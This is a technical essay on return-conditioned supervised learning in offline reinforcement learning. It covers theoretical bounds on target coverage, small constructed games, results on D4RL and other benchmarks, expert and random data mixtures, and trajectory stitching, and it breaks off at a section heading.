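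Theorem 1 limits how far the achieved return can fall below the target, not below the best possible return. It does not limit overshoot, so a policy could exceed a low target and still satisfy the theorem. *Large Language Model-Empowered Decision Transformer for UAV-Enabled Data Collection* (2025) reuses the theorem for drones but introduces it as a bound on the gap to the behaviour policy, which the inequality does not measure.

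Two corollaries connect the theorem to optimal performance. If the user sets the target to the return the best policy would earn without random deviations, the policy falls short of the best policy by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha+3)H^2$. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero for any positive coverage. But $\alpha$ is now the coverage of the optimal return, so the behaviour policy must sometimes act optimally for an entire trajectory. The user must also know the optimal return.

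If rewards are continuous, as in the locomotion tasks, the probability of earning any exact return is normally zero, and so is $\alpha$. Wachi and colleagues therefore use the probability density of the return instead. In the simplest case of their theorem, the achieved return differs from the target by at most $2CH^2\epsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the density of the target return at the start and $C$ is its highest density after any partial history (or 1, if that is larger). Halving $\eta$ doubles this bound, so rarer targets again permit larger errors. $C$ may well be large in long tasks, because with only a few steps left, the recorded agent's return is usually almost fixed.

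### What a rare target costs with finite data

In a deterministic environment, Theorem 1 makes a coverage of one in a billion as good as 50 percent. That can only be true with unlimited data. Theorem 2 covers the difference between the ideal policy $\pi_f$ and a learned policy $\hat\pi_f$, and it requires coverage of at least $\alpha$ in every state, not only at the start. It also assumes that no state is more than $C$ times as common under the ideal policy as in the data. Let $L(\hat\pi)$ be the learned policy's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal one, over the states and returns in the data. Then

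$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L(\hat\pi)}.$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because training averages the error over all the returns in the data, while the user cares about only one of them. Suppose 1 percent of the examples in a state carry the target return. A policy that is right on the other 99 percent and wrong on all of that 1 percent has an average error of 1 percent. It would do well on a validation set drawn from the same data but fail when conditioned on the target return.

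Taken literally, the guarantee is very weak. With $H = 1{,}000$, coverage of 1 percent and $C = 1$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 100 requires an average divergence of half a trillionth of a nat. No network trained on D4RL comes close to that, so the theorem is useful for showing how the error scales.

Corollary 3 replaces $L(\hat\pi)$ with the number of samples $N$. It assumes a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies whose log-probabilities differ by at most $c$, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

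$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C H^2}{\alpha}\,\big(e_N + \sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}\,\big)\right), \qquad e_N = \sqrt[4]{\,c^2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)\,/\,N\,}.$$

Here $e_N$ is the sampling error, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the divergence that remains for the best candidate in $\Pi$. The sampling error shrinks only as the fourth root of $N$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. A target that is ten times rarer needs 10,000 times as much data for the same guarantee.

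That second figure is probably too pessimistic. The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice, once when estimating the loss from samples and once when converting the loss into a difference in behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open whether the rate is the best possible. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for a modified method that still involves both kinds of coverage and the fourth root, but they suspect that the slow rate is an artifact of their analysis. Wachi and colleagues get a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ trajectories, but only in the limit of large $n$ and under regularity conditions, such as a single best setting of the network's parameters. They admit that this looks restrictive for transformers, though a tiny penalty term in the loss can enforce it.

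Adding the bounds from the two theorems gives a bound on the gap to the best possible policy. It has one term each for luck, limited data and what the network can't represent, and $1/\alpha$ multiplies all three. A small flaw in the network may therefore do no harm at a common target but ruin the policy at a rare one. Either more data or a better network could fix that failure, so it is hard to attribute it to the data or the model alone.

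### A deterministic game that needs billions of trajectories

An upper bound can be pessimistic, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which the harm from low coverage is unavoidable. It has four states, two actions in each and no randomness in the environment. We can describe it as a game of $H$ steps. At the first step, the agent enters room A or room B. Each pull of the lever gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0.5 in room B. The other action in either room permanently ends the rewards. The recorded agents choose a room at random, then pull the lever with probability 0.1 at each step in room A and 0.5 in room B.

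The best plan is to enter room A and keep pulling. But consider what the data imply about a target of $k$, a positive whole number. Earning $k$ in room A takes $k$ pulls and then a stop, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.1^k$. In room B it takes $2k$ pulls and then a stop, with probability $0.5 \times 0.25^k$. The ideal policy therefore enters room A 42 percent of the time for a target of 1, 22 percent for a target of 2 and 2 percent for a target of 5. Asking for more makes it less likely to choose the better room. (A target of 0 does favour room A, where agents stop sooner, but the policy then earns nothing.)

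With $H = 20$, the agent can earn up to 19 in room A and 9.5 in room B. Only a target above 9.5 makes the ideal policy enter room A and earn more than room B allows. To earn that much, a recorded agent must have entered room A and pulled at least ten times in a row, which happens in one trajectory out of 20 billion. In general, any return that high has a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$, so every two extra steps make the required dataset ten times larger. A million trajectories would contain about one return of 9, and a policy that learned perfectly from them would reach a target of 9 but earn less than half of the 19 available.

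Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it learns from single steps. One trajectory in 20 includes a pull in room A, so 100 trajectories should contain about five. Each shows that the pull gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same room. Applying the Q-learning equation backwards from the last step gives a pull a value of 1 at that step, 2 at the step before, and 19 when the agent enters the room. The same calculation gives 9.5 for room B. This works even if no recorded agent pulled the lever ten times in a row. However, the learner must assume the lever works the same way at every step, because the recorded agents almost never reach the later steps in room A while the lever still gives rewards.

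Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their result with a published bound for pessimistic soft policy iteration, a dynamic programming method. That bound depends on how well the data cover the states and actions of the best policy, but it has no $1/\alpha$ factor for returns and doesn't require a deterministic environment or a well-chosen target. Its error falls as the inverse square root of the dataset size for an idealised algorithm that can't be run efficiently, and as the inverse fifth root for the practical version, which is slower than RCSL's inverse fourth root.

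Dynamic programming instead needs a condition called Bellman completeness, which means that the network must be able to represent the result of applying the Q-learning update to any function it can represent. A larger network doesn't guarantee this. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) construct deterministic problems in which the best policy and its values are simple functions of the state but the rewards are jagged. Starting from values of zero, a single update produces the reward function, so the number of hidden units a two-layer Q-network needs grows in proportion to the number of states. An RCSL policy needs only a fixed number, but this advantage holds only if the data include an expert trajectory.

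Zhou and colleagues also try to generate trajectories with the missing returns. They train a model of the environment and a copy of the behaviour policy, simulate new trajectories, and keep those whose predicted return exceeds the highest in the dataset. This can help when simulated trajectories combine useful pieces of recorded ones fairly often. It would not help in the lever game, because an accurate copy of the behaviour policy would still need about 20 billion simulated attempts to produce one good trajectory.

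### One random walk, three reward functions

To see whether neural networks run into the same trouble, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a small navigation task. A point moves around a flat plane with a goal region in the centre. The data come from a random walk with a bias towards the top right, and each dataset has 100 trajectories of 400 steps. The experimenters scored this behaviour in three ways:

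- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.
- The sparse reward is 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- The dense reward is 1 in the goal region and decays gradually with distance outside it.

The same walk generates the states and actions in every case, and only the rewards differ. This is close to a controlled test of the effect of returns. The D4RL datasets can't provide such a test because their states, actions and returns all change together.

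The paper compares six algorithms, each trained on 90 percent of the trajectories and validated on the rest. Two were plain behaviour cloning and filtered behaviour cloning, which keeps only the top 2 or 10 percent of trajectories. Two were RCSL methods, RvS and DT. The other two, TD3+BC and IQL (Implicit Q-Learning), used dynamic programming. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to a standard value-learning method, and IQL is a more stable alternative. Each setting ran for 100 test episodes on each of three random seeds, and the paper reports the best setting for each algorithm.

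With the ring of fire, neither RvS nor DT learned to earn a positive return. The sparse reward was also difficult for both, though less so. With the dense reward, both did well, but not as well as IQL. TD3+BC tended to be unstable even with the dense reward, which the experimenters attribute to the data's incomplete coverage of the plane. Plain cloning is a fixed reference because it learns the same biased walk whichever reward the experimenters use.

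The ring of fire shows that the returns in a dataset can vary and still rank trajectories in the wrong order. The ring has a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring. Suppose one walk spends 5 steps in the goal and 12 in the ring, and another never comes near either. Their returns are −7 and 0, and a policy that learns from these returns will associate higher returns with staying away from the centre. With the sparse reward, the same two walks earn 5 and 0, which is the right order, but all the walks that miss the goal earn 0, however close they came. The dense reward also ranks the walks that miss, so every trajectory provides some evidence about where the goal is.

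Low coverage can't fully explain the failures, although the experimenters attribute them to it and order the three rewards by how likely the walk is to earn a high return. The best behaviour is roughly the same under all three rewards, which is to go to the centre and stay there, and the random walk is equally unlikely to do this in each case. The coverage of an optimal return should therefore be tiny even with the dense reward. The returns of mediocre walks change most, and with the dense reward they become a useful guide to the direction of the goal. The success with dense rewards looks like evidence that the networks generalised from those walks to returns that the data hardly contain.

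The experiment also measures performance at the best setting, so it does not test target dependence directly. Choosing the best setting by test performance helps any method with many settings to try. This makes DT's failures more convincing, because it did poorly even at the best of six targets from 0 to 300.

### AntMaze, HalfCheetah and Pen

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran the same six algorithms on three D4RL datasets each for AntMaze, HalfCheetah and Pen. On most of them, TD3+BC and IQL beat both the cloning and the RCSL methods. The gap was starkest in AntMaze, and RCSL could fail dramatically in the larger mazes. (In later runs by Liu and colleagues, RvS reached the goal in the medium "play" maze about 0.1 percent of the time at each of three targets.)

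Low coverage is a plausible explanation for the AntMaze scores, but an overall success rate doesn't establish it. Earlier figures put successes at 20 percent of the medium "play" trajectories, but the ants in that dataset started from many hand-picked places. The relevant measure is how often an ant succeeded from the states that the policy visits in the test. The experimenters also point to a lack of stitching, which they examine in separate experiments. The AntMaze scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

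The HalfCheetah results are an even weaker test of the theory. The experimenters gave DT targets of 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000, but the best returns are 5,309 in the medium dataset and 4,985 in medium-replay. All three targets therefore had zero coverage in both datasets, so the theorems can't be used to predict what DT would do. Similarly, two of the three AntMaze targets, 0.5 and 0.75, are impossible to achieve because every trajectory earns either 0 or 1.

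Pen is the most favourable case for RCSL. Its 25 human demonstrations cover few states but mostly earn good returns, and the rewards are dense. On these data, the RCSL methods beat the cloning methods, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. IQL did about as well as the RCSL methods overall, though DT beat it. The dynamic programming methods did better on the expert dataset, which has 5,000 trajectories. These results fit the theory's distinction between covering returns and covering states. But DT also takes the recent history as input, which the experimenters suggest may explain its lead, so we can't tell from the human data how much the return input contributed.

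### Learning about high returns from low ones

In the theorems, the policy must learn to reach a rare return mostly from the few examples of it, but real networks share parameters across returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that with a small, well-structured set of candidate policies, low-return trajectories could also help the policy learn how to act at high targets. For example, data from a robot walking slowly includes examples of keeping its balance, a skill it also needs to walk fast.

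They see this as RCSL's main advantage over filtered behaviour cloning. If the filter keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the $N$ samples, cloning learns from $\rho N$ samples while RCSL learns from all $N$. But conditioning on return means RCSL has to learn a family of policies, which may require a larger network and cancel some of the benefit.

The bounds don't favour RCSL, however. The sampling error for filtered cloning has no factor of $1/\alpha$, because its training loss counts only the trajectories it imitates. Keeping the top 1 percent raises its error bound by a factor of $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2. For RCSL, a target with 1 percent coverage raises the corresponding term by a factor of 100. Both bounds are worst-case limits, and the RCSL bound allows for a policy that makes all its mistakes at the target return. A network that generalises well should make much smaller errors at rare returns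 than this bound allows, but the theorems don't establish when this will happen.

The examples suggest that how often the data must contain the target return depends on whether the trend among common returns continues up to the target. With dense rewards, walks with higher returns stay closer to the centre, and a policy that extends this trend to still higher returns will head for the goal. In the lever game, the ideal policy chooses room B more and more often as the target rises towards 9.5, but abruptly switches to room A at 10. A network that generalises smoothly from the common returns would keep choosing room B, and a dataset of realistic size would contain almost nothing to correct it.

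## Mixing expert and random trajectories

An easy way to get a wide spread of returns is to combine trajectories from a good policy and a bad one. D4RL's medium-expert datasets do this, and many experiments mix expert data with purely random data. The returns then form two clusters with little or nothing between them. A small example shows what a policy can learn from such data, and why a policy with memory may learn less about its target than one without.

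### An expert and a coin-flipper

A game lasts 100 steps. At each step the agent takes either a good action, which earns 1, or a bad action, which earns 0, and nothing else changes. Half of the recorded trajectories come from an expert that takes the good action 90 percent of the time, and half come from a random policy that takes it 50 percent of the time. The expert's returns cluster around 90, with a standard deviation of 3, and the random policy's returns cluster around 50, with a standard deviation of 5.

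Suppose a recorded trajectory has $n$ steps left and a return-to-go of $g$. Then exactly $g$ of the remaining $n$ actions are good. Both policies ignore the order of their actions, so every arrangement of the good actions is equally likely, and the next action is good with probability

$$\pi^*(\text{good} \mid g, n) = \frac{g}{n}.$$

Both policies give the same result, so the ideal policy does not need to know which one produced a trajectory. It also hits any whole-number target from 0 to 100 exactly. If $g$ equals $n$, it takes the good action at every remaining step, and once $g$ reaches 0, it stops taking that action.

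All this assumes unlimited data. The random policy earns exactly 70 about 23 times in a million, and the expert earns it about twice in 100 million, so a return of 70 appears about once in 86,000 trajectories. A dataset of a million steps has 10,000 trajectories, and two or three of them would have returns from 68 to 78. The network can therefore learn from the data how to start a trajectory for targets near 50 and near 90, but it has to generalise for targets in between.

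The later steps help fill the gap. With ten steps left, about 9 percent of trajectories have a remaining return of exactly 7. The return input of RvS is the average reward per remaining step, which in this game is $g/n$, so a target of 70 at the first step gives the same input as a target of 7 with ten steps left. The right probability is 0.7 in both cases. DT receives the return-to-go undivided, so it has to learn that 70 early on and 7 near the end require the same behaviour.

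### How memory weakens the incentive

Before the first action, using the return lowers the ideal policy's log-loss by 0.107 nats. Almost all of that, 0.102 nats, comes from telling expert trajectories from random ones, and the other 0.005 nats comes from the exact count of good actions.

A policy with memory can soon distinguish expert from random trajectories by their actions, without the return. If the expert takes the good action with probability 0.9 and the random policy takes it with probability 0.5, each good action multiplies the odds in favour of the expert by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each bad action divides them by 5.

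| What the policy knows | Odds in favour of the expert | Log-loss saving from the return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.107 |
| The first 5 actions were good | 19 to 1 | 0.029 |
| The first 10 actions were good | 357 to 1 | 0.007 |
| The source, with 95 steps left | certain | 0.005 |
| The source is the expert, with 10 steps left | certain | 0.059 |
| The source is the expert, at the last step | certain | 0.325 |

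The saving rises again towards the end because a return-to-go of 1 or 0 at the last step reveals the action. For a policy with full memory, the last ten steps account for about 45 percent of the total saving of 3.5 nats, and the policy gains very little from using the return through the long middle of the trajectory. A policy without memory, by contrast, saves at least 0.10 nats at every step.

The ideal policy is $g/n$ with or without memory, so memory matters only for imperfect networks. Suppose a network learns only to infer which source the return probably came from and to copy that source. Without memory, it copies the expert whenever $g/n$ is above about 0.73 and acts randomly otherwise. With a target of 70, it starts by acting randomly and collects reward too slowly, so $g/n$ rises past 0.73 and it switches to copying the expert. It then alternates between the two and finishes within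 a point or two of 70.

With memory, the same network can add the rewards already collected to the return-to-go. The total is always 70, which is about 1,260 times more likely to come from the random policy than from the expert, so the network acts randomly throughout and earns about 50. A third network might use its target only for the first action and base the rest on its own history. It would earn 74 on average for a target of 90 and 66 for a target of 50, so its return would depend only weakly on the target.

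DT has the kind of memory that could cause this. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, 2024) report that the target return hardly influences DT's actions because the transformer gives the return inputs very little attention. Their alternative processes the returns separately and brings achieved returns much closer to the targets. They attribute the problem to the architecture, and the improvement supports that explanation. But the low attention could also be reasonable if the states and actions already reveal whether a trajectory is expert or random.

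Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that DT should receive only the latest return-to-go, since earlier ones differ from it only by rewards already received. Their version passes observations and actions through the transformer, then uses the latest return-to-go to rescale the output. It scored well above DT on D4RL. Hiding the older returns from DT gave only a small improvement, so most of the gain evidently came from how the latest return enters the network. They also tested the tile game 2048, using five million steps from a random agent and an expert, where the new version did no worse than DT. These results are all scores, so they do not establish that the new version depends more on its target than DT does.

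### When the state reveals the source

A policy without memory can also gain little from using its target return, for much the same reason. Suppose every good action moves a robot one metre forward, and the state includes its position and the step number. After 20 steps, the expert is typically at 18 metres and the random policy at 10. The expert is about 1,600 times as likely as the random policy to be at 18 metres, and the random policy is about 27,000 times as likely as the expert to be at 10. The position and step number therefore provide the same information as the history about which policy produced the trajectory.

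The data also contain very few examples of slowing down. Of 10,000 trajectories, about 1,400 from the expert and about one from the random policy are at 18 metres after 20 steps. The network therefore has roughly one trajectory from which to learn how to continue slowly from there. In locomotion tasks the two policies probably share even fewer states, because a body that takes random actions soon falls over or flails on the spot and never reaches the postures of a fast run.

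Real robot data suggest that the behaviour in an episode can identify the policy that produced it even when the return does not. *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) used data from a three-fingered robot that pushes or lifts a cube. Each task had an expert dataset and a mixed dataset whose returns formed two peaks. On the pushing task, the expert and weaker policies earned quite different returns, and keeping the highest-return episodes largely solved the problem. On the lifting task, the returns overlapped heavily, partly because even the expert sometimes failed.

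The team trained a classifier to recognise expert behaviour from single state-action pairs. The first positive examples came from the top 10 percent of episodes by return, and the negative examples paired real or random states with random or mismatched actions. The team used the classifier to score every step of each episode, kept the episodes with a high average score and retrained the classifier on them. They repeated this until the selection stopped changing, then won the competition by cloning the selected episodes, with some further data augmentation.

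The datasets had no labels for the source, so the team judged the classifier by how well the cloned policy performed. The team also averaged over whole episodes of 750 or 1,500 steps, so the results don't show how soon the source becomes recognisable. Still, for a return-conditioned policy trained on the lifting data, the robot's behaviour would have been a better clue to the source than the return.

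### Experiments on random-expert mixtures

If random and expert trajectories visit different states, even a policy with no return input should be able to learn from the mixture. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) found a case of this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*. Their benchmark, V-D4RL, resembles D4RL but gives the policy camera images instead of joint positions. They trained plain behaviour cloning and DrQ+BC, a value-learning method with an added imitation term, on a mixture of 500,000 random steps and 500,000 expert steps.

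Cloning did surprisingly well on cheetah-run, a task that rewards a two-legged body for speed. The experimenters think this is because the random and expert policies mostly visit different states, so the network seldom has to average contradictory actions. They did not measure how much the states overlap. The two policies presumably share some early states, where the squared loss may help. Uniformly random actions average out to about zero, so in those states the clone should output roughly half of the expert's action. That could be enough to move the body into states that only the expert visited.

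Medium-expert data caused more problems, which the experimenters attributed to greater overlap between the states of the two policies. On a scale where 100 is the maximum return, cloning the walker's expert data scored 91.5, but cloning its medium-expert data scored only 47.7, well below that dataset's average of 70.4. Cloning the medium data alone scored 40.9, only slightly worse. For cheetah-run, the medium-expert clone scored 57.5, compared with a dataset average of 70.7.

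Neither method in this experiment receives a target, so we can't learn from it whether a return-conditioned policy would ignore one. The same is true of the robot policies trained without instructions.

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, varied the share of good data much more systematically. They created 32 datasets for four simulated bodies by mixing random data with 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent of expert or medium data. They trained behaviour cloning and three value-based methods, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC, on each dataset with five random seeds.

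With ordinary sampling, all four methods made poor use of the good trajectories when these were rare. The value-based methods coped much better at 50 percent. Keeping only the top 10 percent of trajectories helped slightly overall but was no help at the 1 percent share, where most of the trajectories that pass the filter are still random. (Sampling high-return trajectories more often worked considerably better.)

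Hong and colleagues measured only scores and did not test a return-conditioned method. When expert trajectories are rare, the return should be less useful to such a method for predicting actions, as it was when the bad action was rare. In the 100-step game, conditioning on the return reduces the prediction loss at the first step by 0.107 nats when 50 percent of trajectories are expert, 0.039 when 10 percent are, and 0.009 when 1 percent are.

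*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) varies the share of expert data for DT itself. The policy controls traffic lights to clear a route for an emergency vehicle. Its training data come from an expert controller, with the remainder split equally between random and noisy controllers. The vehicle's average travel time was 126.3 seconds with no expert data, 98.7 with 30 percent, 91.4 with 50 percent, 88.6 with 70 percent, 96.2 with 90 percent and 118.5 with expert data alone. On the 70 percent mixture, removing the return input and retraining raised the time to 112.3 seconds. With the return input kept, lowering the target from 100 to −400 steadily raised the time from 72.4 to 138.2 seconds, which directly measures the policy's dependence on the target.

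This experiment would be close to ideal, but the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives a minimum travel time of 120 seconds for an average route, well above most of the average travel times it reports. The reward includes one point per metre and only small penalties for queues, so a completed trip on an average route of 1,800 metres should return well over 1,000, yet all the target returns are 100 or less.

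The paper's explanation for the expert-only model's poor result is also untested. It attributes the result to a failure of return conditioning, because the model never saw a broad range of returns. But a policy that ignores its target and imitates an expert should still perform like the expert. The paper reports no sweep of targets for this model, so a target far from any return the expert earned could have caused the poor result instead.

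### Adding random data to an existing dataset

Bhargava and colleagues added an equal amount of random data to ordinary datasets in two ways. First, they ran a uniformly random policy from sampled starting states, which added bad behaviour mainly near the start of the task. Second, they let a trained DT act for several steps, inserted one random action, and repeated the process. This spread the random actions along the whole route to the goal, including states that a good policy visits.

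They applied both to D4RL and to Robomimic, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, and compared DT, CQL and behaviour cloning. DT and CQL lost less than 10 percent of their scores on average, while cloning lost more. CQL was much less predictable than DT. On demonstrations from a skilled operator, its score collapsed on the task of lifting a block but nearly doubled on the task of moving a can. Cloning lost little on Robomimic's machine-generated data, probably because those data were already so mixed that more bad actions made little difference.

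The two kinds of random data gave similar results, which is a little surprising. A fully random trajectory earns a low return, which distinguishes it from the good data. A single random action in an otherwise good trajectory may hardly change the return, so that action should be hard to identify from the return. But most of the actions in that trajectory are still good, and a network that averages over them loses little performance. DT's robustness may therefore have different causes in the two cases.

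The experiment measured only scores, and DT differs from cloning in its architecture and, on D4RL, its memory, as well as its return input. The comparison between DT and a similar transformer without the return input, which came up earlier, isolates the return better, because neither model had any memory. These are the success rates on Robomimic's machine-generated data:

| Task and rewards | With the return | Without the return |
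|---|---|---|
| Lift, sparse | 96.0 | 77.9 |
| Lift, dense | 94.0 | 68.0 |
| Can, sparse | 92.8 | 48.7 |
| Can, dense | 82.4 | 44.0 |

The return input made a difference of between 18 and 44 percentage points here, compared with less than two on the skilled operator's demonstrations. This is good evidence that DT uses the return when the data are of mixed quality and no history is available. The results don't show how it would behave at intermediate targets, and the experimenters didn't repeat the comparison on the datasets with added random data.

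### Two clusters or a gradual range

Returns vary more gradually in medium-replay datasets than in medium-expert datasets, where they form two clusters. Standard deviation is a poor measure of this difference. In V-D4RL's cheetah-run data, it is 185 for medium-expert and 145 for medium-replay, but the medium-expert dataset has no returns between 578, the medium agent's highest, and 843, the expert's lowest. Half of the medium-replay returns are spread between 48 and 303.

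Two walker datasets allow a rough comparison of return distributions with different shapes. Lu and colleagues' medium-expert dataset has two clusters of returns, with an average of 704. An older dataset with the same name comes from the second half of a training run and has a continuous range of returns, with an average of 674. Their model-based method scored 43.9 on the two clusters and 72.3 on the continuous range, although its results varied a lot between seeds. DrQ+BC scored higher on the two clusters, with 86.4 compared to 73.3 on the continuous range. Neither shape was better for both methods, and neither method receives a target return.

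For DT, Bhargava and colleagues' D4RL results favour two clusters. These are the scores with dense rewards, averaged over the three bodies:

| Dataset | DT | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert (two clusters) | 103.6 | 47.7 | 105.4 |
| Medium-replay (gradual range) | 65.2 | 14.6 | 78.4 |

The comparison favors the two-cluster medium-expert datasets. The medium-replay datasets, whose returns vary more gradually, are much smaller and contain worse trajectories. The best trajectories average about 106 in medium-expert and 77 in medium-replay, so DT reached about 98 percent of the best return in medium-expert and 85 percent in medium-replay. Testing at one high target also favors medium-expert, because half of its steps come from high-return trajectories and the gap between its clusters doesn't matter if no target falls in it.

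Intermediate targets are a harder test. Chen and colleagues varied DT's target on the medium-replay datasets and found that target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task, with an almost perfect match for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. DT can therefore follow its target even though it has a memory, at least when the returns in the data cover a gradual range. RvS also responds to its target on Walker2d medium-expert, where the returns form two clusters, but it has no memory and so is more likely to rely on the return.

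One of Bhargava and colleagues' settings happens to test DT in the gap between two clusters. The only target they list for HalfCheetah is the usual 6,000, which in the medium-expert data lies between the medium agent's best return of 5,309 and the expert's average of 10,656. DT scored 91.7, which corresponds to a return of about 11,100, nearly twice its target. At that pace, the robot would have reached a return of 6,000 after about 540 of the 1,000 steps, then kept running at full speed with a negative return-to-go. DT therefore achieved an excellent score with very poor return alignment. We would expect this from a network that identifies the expert's run from posture and recent actions and continues it whatever the target, though a test with only one target can't rule out that a much lower one would have slowed the robot down.

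## Why trajectories must share states, and what stitching adds

The HalfCheetah policy that overshot its target had very little data on slowing down. To show that a lower target requires a different action, the data must include trajectories that pass through the same states as the high-return ones but have different actions there and lower returns.

Stitching is the further task of joining parts of several trajectories to reach a return that no single trajectory earned from the same start. Having trajectories to stitch is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to learn to follow its target.

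### What counts as the same state

If no two trajectories share a state, each state appears with exactly one action and one return. The policy can then predict the action from the state alone, and the data contain no information about other target returns in that state. For the policy to learn to follow its target, trajectories must share states, take different actions there, and earn different returns afterwards.

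In continuous spaces, trajectories almost never meet exactly. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. A simulated robot's state has many more dimensions than the fly's position, yet DT and RvS follow their targets on some D4RL datasets. They can because a network gives similar outputs for similar states, so trajectories only need to pass close to each other.

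How close two trajectories must come to count as sharing a state depends on the network. Suppose two walkers cross a field 10 centimetres apart. One turns left and earns 10, and the other turns right and earns 4. A network whose output hardly changes over 10 centimetres can fit both turns only by using the return, but one that can distinguish the two positions can fit the turns from position alone, which makes the return redundant. A large network could therefore memorise the actions in a dataset from which a smaller one would learn to depend on the target. But if a thin wall runs between the two paths, a network too smooth to distinguish them may send the agent into the wall.

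For a policy with memory, the history is part of the state. Two trajectories that reach the same place from different directions share a state for RvS but not for DT, at least until DT's window of recent steps no longer includes the different approaches.

### Targets without stitching, and stitching without targets

The game with two levers that give returns of 10 and 4 shows that target dependence doesn't require stitchable data. Each trajectory is a single pull, so there is nothing to stitch, but a policy can still learn to hit either target.

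A policy can also miss the best path because it follows its target closely. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2023) describes a shortest-path task with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for falling into a fail state. One recorded trajectory reaches the goal by a roundabout route, and another starts along the shortest path but falls into a fail state. Given a high target, the policy copies the roundabout trajectory from the first step, because the correct first step appears only in the trajectory with the very low return. Q-learning finds the shortest path easily.

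Zhou and colleagues construct a stitchable dataset that a policy with memory can fit without using its target. An agent takes two steps and can earn 0 or 1 at each. One recorded trajectory earns 0 and then 1, and the other earns 1 and then 0. An agent that copied the 1-point step from each would earn 2. But both recorded returns are 1, so the return doesn't help predict the first action. It doesn't help a policy with memory predict the second action either, because the first action already determines it.

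A policy without memory can use its return-to-go at the second step, where 1 goes with the 1-point action and 0 with the other. In a deterministic environment, a state like this always exists if stitching can improve the return, because two trajectories must leave a shared state with different returns-to-go, and an action there or later must account for the difference. The target is informative where that action is chosen, but the agent may need guidance earlier.

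### An informative target in the wrong state

Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolate this problem with three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and episodes of two steps. The data come from two processes:

- **From $s_0$**: half of the trajectories take action $a_0$ and earn nothing. The other half take $a_1$, which leads to $s_2$, but they always take $a_0$ there and also earn nothing.
- **From $s_1$**: every trajectory goes to $s_2$ and takes $a_1$ there, which earns 1.

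The test starts in $s_0$, where the best plan is to take $a_1$ twice. (The paper's text writes $s_1$ in places where the argument needs $s_0$.)

Every trajectory from $s_0$ earned 0, so the ideal policy is undefined there for a target of 1. With a target of 0, it takes $a_1$ half the time. The target is still 0 when it reaches $s_2$, so it takes $a_0$ there and earns nothing. The user can do better only by breaking the usual update rule and setting the target to 0 in $s_0$ but 1 in $s_2$. Even then, the policy succeeds only half the time, because nothing in the data favours $a_1$ at the first step.

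Yet $s_2$ is the kind of shared state that target dependence requires. If the two processes contribute equally many trajectories, two thirds of the visits to $s_2$ come from $s_1$. For a policy without memory, knowing the return then removes all 0.637 nats of uncertainty about the action in $s_2$. The target therefore determines the policy's action there, but this doesn't help the policy choose an action in $s_0$.

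With memory, the return doesn't help predict the action even in $s_2$, because the starting state already determines it. DT therefore does worse in this example. No trajectory from $s_0$ through $s_2$ earned a return of 1, so DT has no example to follow even if the user changes the target to 1 on reaching $s_2$. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it learns that $a_1$ is worth 1 in $s_2$, and therefore also in $s_0$.

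### Defaulting to the common behaviour

A neural network might still generalise to a target of 1 in $s_0$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with their moving point, using sparse rewards and a wall that limits the routes to the goal. In their "stitch-easy" dataset, some trajectories begin in the region where the test starts and move upwards, and the rest begin on the left and move to the goal.

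RvS did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods and better than filtered behaviour cloning. Every trajectory from the starting region moves up, so RvS could learn to move up regardless of its target. It then reached states where the trajectories that headed for the goal had high returns, and the target may well have helped there. Filtered behaviour cloning presumably discarded the upward trajectories because they earned nothing. DT failed completely. Given a history that began in the starting region, it continued to the top, as every recorded trajectory with such a history had done.

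The "stitch-hard" dataset adds trajectories that go right from the starting region. These also earn nothing, but the most common action there is now to go right. RvS failed on this dataset and did no better than filtered cloning. Its high target had evidently not been what sent it upwards in stitch-easy. (TD3+BC struggled too, which the experimenters attribute to instability and to its imitation term.)

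In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) checked more directly whether a policy that appeared to stitch was using its target. They trained DT on a world of seven states, giving it a goal state instead of a target return. In all ten training runs, it reached a goal that no recorded trajectory had reached from that starting state. But changing the goal didn't change its first action, because the recorded action in the starting state was always the same and DT had learned it.

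In a modified version of the data, the correct action in the starting state depended on the goal, and DT failed in all ten runs. It had succeeded earlier only because it could ignore the goal.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

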